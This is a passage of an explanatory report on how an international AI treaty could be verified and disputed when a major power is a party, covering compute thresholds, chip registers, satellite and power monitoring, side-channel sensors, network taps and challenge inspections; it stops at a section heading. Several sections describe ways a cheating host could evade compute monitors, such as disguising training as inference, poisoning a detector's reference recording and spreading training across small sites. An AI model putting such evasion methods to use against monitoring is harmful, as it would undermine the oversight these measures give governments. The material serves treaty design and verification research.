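# Verification and dispute resolution in an international AI treaty that binds a major power

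## What an AI treaty would have to check, and why a major power changes the problem

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit or monitor the development of advanced artificial intelligence. No treaty now in force does that. Proposals for one borrow mostly from arms control, and their usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and monitors the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles.

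The United States and China matter most to an AI treaty because they lead the field, and they would also be the hardest for others to hold to it. A major power here means any state that has a veto in the UN Security Council or hosts so much AI computing that a treaty would fail without it. The United States and China meet both conditions.

States make treaties by consent. No world legislature can impose one, and most arms treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined but later left. Inspectors likewise have only the rights the treaty gives them, and an international court can hear a case only if the parties have accepted its authority. States therefore have to agree, before any dispute begins, on powers that may later be used against any of them.

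Verification, compliance findings and enforcement are separate activities, though discussions of whether a treaty "works" tend to conflate them. Verification is the collection and assessment of evidence on whether a party is keeping the treaty. A compliance finding is a judgement, based on that evidence, about whether a party has broken a particular obligation. Depending on the treaty, it may be made by an expert body, a council of member states, a court or another government. Enforcement is what other states then do to end the breach or penalize it. The 1991 START treaty, for example, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 nuclear warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side verified the limits by counting missiles by satellite and during visits. Whether a disputed launcher counted towards the 1,600 was a question of compliance. If one side broke the treaty, the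 other could respond by protesting, halting its own disarmament or withdrawing. Good evidence is of little use if nobody has the authority to judge it, and even a sound finding may not lead to enforcement.

### What there is to limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at all mental work), has written the two fullest drafts of an AI treaty. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, went online at If Anyone Builds It in September 2025 as a companion to a book on the same theme. It would create an agency with a technical secretariat (the permanent expert staff) and a fifteen-seat executive council, the small group of member states that takes decisions between full conferences. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have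 a seat, but no veto. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed in November 2025 and has since been revised. Its council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could grow. Both drafts aim to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Many governments and experts reject that aim. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it is missing, and the first draft acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law. The clauses on inspections and voting are still worth studying, because a much milder treaty would need such clauses too.

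Both drafts start from the training run, the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters. They measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and set compute thresholds above which a run must be declared, monitored or stopped. The If Anyone Builds It draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. A party that plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 must report it beforehand, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. Smaller runs need no permission. These limits are low enough that nobody could lawfully train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b again, though anyone can download both models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training them took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

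A second set of limits concerns chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the unit used to measure capacity, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. An undeclared data centre above that limit would violate the treaty, whatever its owner was running there. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Some arithmetic shows how the limit on chips supports the limit on training. An H100 performs at most 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

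10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years. At half of peak speed, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume when they price training runs, it takes four. A hidden site with a thousand H100s would need only twelve days at peak, or a little over three weeks at half speed. This is the violator's breakout time, the time it needs to reach the forbidden result once it starts to cheat, and it sets the pace for everything that inspectors and councils do afterwards. The same sum exposes a gap lower down. Sixteen chips, which may legally sit in an undeclared room, can finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. For runs near that lower threshold, the duty to report rests largely on the honesty of the party.

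Computing is a practical thing to regulate because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and draw a lot of power. Algorithms and finished model files are harder to detect. But the amount of computing used is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep raising the capability that a given amount of FLOP can produce. The drafts try to cover this weakness by restricting research as well, but evidence of banned research would have to come from interviews and whistleblowers, which is a much weaker basis for accusing anyone.

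Other proposals would restrict certain uses of AI rather than its development. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes ideas of this kind that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026. Sisson would let only humans decide to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments could otherwise agree to the same words and build quite different systems. A rule about use is hard to check from outside, since the same computers can switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one within hours.

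### What sets a major power apart

Many arms treaties send serious violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If the accused is one of the five, it can block the decision at the final step of the official process, and all parties know this from the start.

A major power also hosts a large share of the world's computing, which is a separate and, for AI, perhaps worse difficulty. When a small party shuts inspectors out, they lose access to a small share of the world's chips. The United States and China are home to most frontier AI development, so if either refuses access, inspectors can no longer check much of what the treaty covers, and the other country has little reason to stay. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–Chinese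 pause that nobody else joined would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Either country can therefore end the agreement by leaving, which gives it leverage over how hard the others press an inspection. The sites also contain the information the host most wants to keep secret, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

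Sanctions are the usual response to a proven breach, but a major power can withstand them or retaliate. China met American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, which cut the supply to the United States, as the Associated Press recalled in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026). When the United States tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, which gave it a ready countermeasure. On China's ability to withstand sanctions, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because China was building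 its own. He added that China was probably many years behind, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States can also retaliate, since a state that punished it would risk losing its supply of advanced American chips. Pressure may still have some effect. One economist told The Straits Times that China badly needed the spiral of export controls to stop. But a state that sanctions a major power also harms itself, and must want compliance enough to keep accepting that harm.

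### The path of a suspected violation

Suppose satellite images show new power lines and cooling equipment at a site in China or the United States that the host country has never declared. The other side's analysts compare the images with chip sales and intercepted communications. This is monitoring, and it needs nobody's permission. Finding out what the building contains requires going inside, so a party asks for an inspection. The treaty determines whether a council must approve it first. The host may admit the inspectors, delay them or show them only part of the building. The parties then exchange formal questions and answers, which treaties call clarification, and may ask neutral experts to establish the facts. If the parties disagree about what the treaty means, a court or an arbitration panel might rule on it.

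If the suspicion survives all that, the treaty body can refer the case to the Security Council. If a veto stops it there, the parties may try to decide by majority somewhere else. In the end states respond, alone or together, with anything from a protest to cutting off chip supplies. Scher and colleagues would go as far as disrupting a forbidden project. Real cases seldom follow this order. A host can also resist in different ways along the way, by locking a gate, leaving a letter unanswered, denying that a court has jurisdiction or casting a veto, but blocking one step need not block the others.

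### Diplomacy in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on any limit that someone else would check. In September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, they held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit and a text from the Chinese State Council describe the outcome in nearly identical terms. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's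 name for AI. The next exchange is promised "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

The AI agreement contains nothing beyond that, with no limits, declarations of facilities or inspections. For this reason, an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The closest precedent is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963.

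Even a hotline needs reporting rules and officials willing to answer it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Straits Times noted that Chinese officials declined to take American calls on the existing military line during the spy-balloon affair of February 2023. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account with links to Chinese state media, called for the November talks to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should follow if it fails to. This is not official policy, but it is close to a request for a compliance rule, if only for incident reports.

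Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not commit to slowing development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and by Bessent's account agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that neither side had put this into a written statement, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts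 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. That same week Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next official round was due on 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled. It remains unclear whether the two sides met on the 27th and what came of it.

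Talks in wider forums are no further along. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that many of the 2025 discussions on AI and security were still exploratory and focused more on terms and concerns than on remedies.

### The dispute over whether anyone could check

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, rejects the idea of an AI treaty with China. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September, as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was contrasting AI with Cold War nuclear arms, and added that China had already rejected a slowdown. If he is right, a treaty would restrain only the side that complied.

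Chinese statements mostly do not address foreign inspection. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN as the main channel. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, favours safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on civil aviation. He spoke at a forum in Hong Kong where Chinese experts opposed a general slowdown of AI, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. None of the three offered or refused to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres. Yuyuan Tantian set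 the condition that the United States first show that safety rules bind its own companies.

Scher and colleagues hold that verification is practical because a state needs thousands of costly chips to train a frontier model, and others can trace where the chips go. They do not claim that this will last, since chips may spread, supply chains may loosen, and some advances in AI could rule out reliable monitoring. The War on the Rocks article is more doubtful about verification even now. It points out that AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and gives states good reason to hide what they have.

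These people are partly talking about different things. Sacks spoke of AI commitments in general, and he is probably right about many of them. An outsider would probably struggle to confirm that a Chinese or American laboratory had given up a line of research, or that an officer had really weighed a machine's advice before acting on it. But his claim is too sweeping for very large training runs, which need buildings, electricity and hardware that other states can look for. Scher and colleagues offer a design that no pair of rivals has tried. A hidden site with a thousand chips, far smaller than a giant data centre but larger than sixteen chips in a back room, could complete a forbidden run in under a month, so a good deal depends on whether outsiders could find it in time.

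## Monitoring from outside and through the chips

Anyone monitoring an AI treaty has to find out whether a country's declared data centres do only what the country says they do, and whether it has other, undeclared chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem this way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Most of the new technology helps only with declared data centres, but a government that seriously meant to cheat would probably start with undeclared ones.

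Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices: one taps the cables between chips, and the other uses sensors to measure such things as power draw. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. In their view, each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and several together would compensate if one failed. But they were considering activities that use thousands of chips for months. MIRI's treaty drafts forbid much smaller ones, including a run that a thousand chips can finish in a month.

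When the suspected state is a major power, it also matters which methods it can refuse. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods on that basis. Five need little or no help from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper calls all five national technical means, although the term more often covers only a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the state's permission. Chips that report their location, or raise an alarm when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose, need rules about how companies make them. The United States or China could turn inspectors away or refuse to install such chips, but neither could stop the other's satellites from passing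 overhead.

### Registers and supply chains

The simplest evidence is a declaration in which each party lists its large data centres, the chips in them and the training it plans. The treaty's staff keep the register. A declaration proves nothing on its own, since a country may have left things out, but it gives everyone else a statement to test. It is easier to prove that a country left out a building full of chips than to prove what a computation was for.

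Production and sales records are a good check on the list because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave, all with existing technology. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places, since a longer delay suggests a greater distance. It would sign its answers with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the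 key could fake the location. Inspection by video link is already fairly well established, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which presents export-control enforcement as a chance to test methods for a later treaty.

A register started now would miss many of the chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a thousand times as many as a hidden site with a thousand chips would need.

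States can also smuggle chips, keep old ones or make their own. Domestic production matters most for China, whose factories would supply both the chips and the records of them. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. A state is more likely to under-report the output of a known factory, and inspectors would have to enter the factory to check.

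### Satellites and electricity

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled plant to shed the heat, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a twelve-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten compared this reasoning with the results of a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

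Electricity records have the same weakness. Unlike most businesses, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but small ones are hard to tell apart from other steady users. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses have much the same pattern of power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, so even a known computing centre may be doing something harmless.

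A state that wants to hide a site can put it underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They worked from public research, and intelligence agencies may well see more. Satellite monitoring is ready now, but power records are harder to obtain because the suspected state's own utilities hold them.

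### What the sixteen-chip limit buys

Since outsiders will miss small sites, MIRI's drafts are meant to make them useless. At full speed, the sixteen H100s that a party may leave undeclared would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would take 18 days and 5 years. A violator that wants to go faster needs a bigger cluster, which it must either declare or hide.

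Larger clusters, also at 40% of full speed, would take this long:

| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Seen from outside, following Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years | No distinctive sign |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 80 years | Resembles ordinary commercial buildings |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it |
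| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 10 months | Difficult to hide |

Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A violator would then need roughly 100,000 chips for ten months. At 10^24 FLOP, a thousand chips would be enough, and satellites would probably miss them. The lower threshold is therefore harder to verify, but the higher one would allow much of the training that MIRI wants to stop.

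Better algorithms weaken the sixteen-chip limit even if everyone obeys it. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability to a tenth, sixteen chips could achieve in six months what used to take them five years. Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model, is a more direct way to get around the limit. If the 1,008 chips in sixty-three rooms of sixteen could work together without losing speed, they would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

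Scher and Thiergart expect violators to try this. One of their remedies is to limit the connections out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can still answer users but cannot exchange the updates that training requires. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, published in August 2026, reports that such limits separated training from inference (the running of a finished model) in its experiments. However, the limits can be applied only to chips that have been found.

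A model can also be trained further after its first long run. The If Anyone Builds It draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, an amount sixteen chips can reach in 73 days at full speed or six months at 40%. The existing model could be one that anyone can download. Models also give better answers with more computing time per answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

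### People inside the project

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Any of these people might reveal a hidden site or a banned experiment that no sensor would pick up.

A whistleblower programme is meant to make that more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff read, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false statements. The treaty's officials would also meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to cut off contact. Rewards might also help. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. After Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle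 a case over its misuse of customers' money, the three whistleblowers received $83 million.

That precedent is only partly applicable, because the commission is an American agency that protects people who inform on companies under American law. A treaty might ask an engineer on a secret state project to inform on their own government, which could well treat it as espionage. A violator can also keep the team small, loyal and under surveillance, and the team can shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

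Interviews require less courage from staff, because officials look for inconsistencies between their accounts. They still depend on the host making people available and on any who lie doing so unconvincingly. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research on better lie detectors, which governments could abuse. National intelligence agencies can work without the host's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them, but their evidence is harder for third parties to check. All of these methods could start quickly, but nobody can predict how much they would detect.

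### Sensors on declared chips

Once a data centre is on the register, monitors have to establish what its chips are doing. The chips already report their own power use and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used those readings to look for training workloads, including 59 they had disguised as something else. Their detector averaged about 98% accuracy across the kinds of disguise but caught the hardest kind only 43% of the time. Worse, the readings pass through software the host controls, so a determined host could forge them.

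A sensor clamped around the power cable avoids that problem. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that such a probe could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. Their detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even without prior examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed small updates to part of the model into ordinary inference. The detector caught 48 to 88% of these, depending on the model, and at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for detecting the dip.

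Two months later, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded only the work that the host had declared and flagged anything that looked different, so he did not need to guess how a cheating host might disguise training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

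Kimpson also found a serious weakness. The host controls the chip while the monitors make their reference recording, so it could slip some training into the recording. When he added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the equipment missed all of one well-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Monitors would have to supervise the recording and periodically test their equipment with training they had hidden themselves. Both experiments used a single H200 chip at Amodo Design, a company that has also built a prototype network tap. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and neither experiment is much evidence of how monitoring would work in a hall with thousands of chips and hundreds of different jobs.

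How much computing took place is another matter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. The energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the numbers that the chip multiplies, and the host controls all of these. It can run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else. Leaving aside a small allowance for fans and idle power, the energy limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

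h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden,

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work fills, r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that one declared operation might plausibly cost, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation can cost. Suppose declared work fills half the machine and costs between one and two units of energy per operation, while hidden work costs one. Then hidden work worth half the machine's capacity fits under the same electricity bill.

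On Nvidia's older A100 chips, hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times what the whole machine could do in its declared number format, because hidden work can use a faster format. An actual schedule designed to cheat the meter hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. When the monitors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, and the host accepted the strictest set of restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. Even that fraction of a data centre with 10,000 H100s would be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in about twenty days.

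### Taps and repeated computations

Repeating the declared work requires a trustworthy record of it. A network tap can provide one by copying the data that passes between servers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design in which the host keeps the data and the tap gives the other side only a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Later, the other side picks records at random, and the host must bring the originals into a sealed room, where computers from both countries repeat the work and compare results. If a record does not match its hash, or the work does not give the declared result, something is wrong.

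Random checks can be very effective. Suppose a host has disguised 500 forbidden computations as permitted ones, and the other side repeats the computation behind one record in every hundred, chosen at random. The chance that it misses all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. This assumes that repeating a computation always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues warn that hosts may be able to invent records that pass, and that researchers still need to develop tests for such fakes. A host could also tamper with the tap or send data by a route that the tap does not cover. The most complete taps would have to sit on links deep inside the servers, which would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware. Monitors also cannot use encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key.

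Two groups, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, have built prototype taps, according to MIRI. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, published a draft design for such a system to invite criticism, before anyone had attacked a working version in the laboratory. He wants suppliers to be able to fit it to existing data centres within weeks or months, and wants it to cost less than a tenth as much as the AI hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another design for recording a cluster's traffic, which relies entirely on other methods to find undeclared chips.

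### Chips that certify their own work

In hardware attestation, the chip itself certifies what it has run. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software, which can then sign a record of the code and data used in each job. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program both have read and see only the result. Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, and the UK AI Security Institute has used technology of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test AI models confidentially.

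A genuine certificate would show what a chip has done more exactly than any other method could. But an attacker who finds a flaw in the chip or extracts its signing key can forge certificates. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Beijing would also have to trust hardware made by an American company, or Washington hardware made by a Chinese one, and outsiders cannot check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues estimate that if a basic flaw were found, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

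Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about the security features that chips already have. Baker and colleagues think these features could probably be hacked, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that they would withstand a well-resourced state. For a treaty between the United States and China, these doubts seem justified, at least until both sides have tried hard to defeat the chips' security.

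Whichever device produces the record, someone must examine it without taking the secrets it contains. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that the rivals would build, maintain and secure together. The host would bring its model and training records, and the other side would bring its tests. The centre would first check that the records matched the hashes handed over earlier, then run the tests and release only the agreed result. It could confirm, for example, that a model came from a particular training run and that the run stayed below the limit.

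A spy might still smuggle data out or interfere with the machines, and a host could choose not to submit its forbidden work. If the centre stood on one party's territory, that party could seize it when leaving the treaty. Nobody has built such a centre for this purpose, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for one among the research still to be done. Cankaya's design tries to remove the need for a chip that both sides trust by having each side bring its own machines and compare the answers.

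### How soon any of this could work

Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need heavy investment first. They also find that governments may never accept checks on other agreements, above all detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, because of technical and political barriers. Research and policy changes made now, they conclude, would lower the costs and security risks of verification later. They judge that rules on computing in data centres, the main subject of an AI treaty, cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design and install. New features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce the new chips and then replace the old ones.

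They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work in detail. These assumptions make their optimism more persuasive, but it still depends on governments wanting the result. Scher and Thiergart, writing a year earlier, thought that most methods needed years of research, but that inspectors with physical access could often stand in for missing technology.

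The experiments of 2026 fit the slower estimate better. Researchers have good results from single chips and a few prototype taps, but have not yet shown that the equipment would hold up in a large data centre against a hostile state. Funding has also been modest. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of monitoring devices in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Delay is a particular problem in this field because AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997 (AMC Insights 2026). A treaty signed now would have to rely at first on satellites, trade records, informants and people counting chips.

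### Hidden sites, military computers and ambiguous alarms

The sensors and taps cannot show that a country has no other chips. Customs records, informants and intelligence can make a hidden site less likely, and each month without a discovery may add some confidence. But a thousand chips are few enough to go missing from the records, and satellites could overlook them in an ordinary-looking building. A government that suspects such a site may have little evidence beyond an unexplained shipment and a nervous informant, which would be unlikely to persuade a third country.

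Military facilities are hard to monitor even when everyone knows where they are. If the treaty exempts them, they become the obvious place for a forbidden run. If it covers them, the host has to let foreign equipment near computers that may hold war plans, and would worry about what a rival could learn. Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres built in containers, which monitors would check before an army moved them to a secret location. This might keep the location secret, but the other side would still need some assurance about what happened there. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

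Alarms can also be ambiguous. Kimpson's monitor reacted to almost all undeclared work, including work that had nothing to do with AI. It also went off during a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded every update, so it produced no model. An alarm meant only that the chip was doing something the host had not declared. Cankaya adds that a hash may fail to match because of a software fault or a cosmic ray. A host that was cheating could use that excuse, and a suspicious rival could refuse to believe it even when it was true. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and if necessary demand that the host pause the cluster. The host can refuse at any of these steps.

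## Challenge inspections and the vote that authorises them

Monitoring from outside can raise suspicions about a building, but someone usually has to go inside to count the chips. Most treaty inspections are routine visits to sites that a party has declared. In a challenge inspection, one party names a site, declared or not, explains its suspicion, and asks inspectors to visit at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed procedure for challenge inspections, and Scher and colleagues modelled theirs on it.

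### From the request to the report

The basic rules for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Any party may request an inspection of any place in another party's territory. The request goes to the executive council and to the director-general, who heads the technical secretariat. It must give the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The requesting party can withhold the exact location from the host until 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

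The director-general picks the inspection team and must leave out nationals of the accusing state and the host state. The accusing state may send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report will then record the refusal.

After that the two sides negotiate over access, on a timetable set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site or propose a wider one. It must bring the team to one of the two boundaries within 36 hours. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, the host's boundary becomes the official one, but the host must still let the inspectors inside the accuser's boundary no later than 108 hours after they entered the country. Counting the 12 hours' notice, a host can therefore keep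 them outside for five days without breaking a rule. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours.

Inside the boundary, the host and the inspection team negotiate what the team may see. The rules for this, called managed access, let inspectors answer a compliance question while unrelated secrets stay hidden. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors choose a random sample of buildings. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation. It must also allow as much access as its constitution permits, which in the United States means access within the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

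The final report contains the team's factual findings and its assessment of how far the host cooperated. Every party receives a copy. The council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, the council may consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

These rules would only partly suit an AI treaty. In five days, a hidden site with a thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform 1.7 × 10^23 operations, more than MIRI's drafts allow for further training of an existing model. The host could also use the time to empty the building, since a thousand H100s fill 125 standard eight-chip servers, which fit in a few lorries. Under the chemical weapons rules, the host need not start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors enter the country, a full day after it had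 notice of the visit. Inspectors may check departing lorries but not people or their private cars, so someone could carry out a finished model on a disk in their pocket.

Managed access, which lets the inspected state cover servers and log off computers, would hinder inspectors much less under a treaty that limited chips as well as training than under one that limited only training. Inspectors can hardly establish what those computers were doing last week, but they can count chips without reading anything stored on them. Under MIRI's drafts, a large undeclared cluster is itself a violation, so inspectors would not have to show what it was used for.

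### Which way the vote runs

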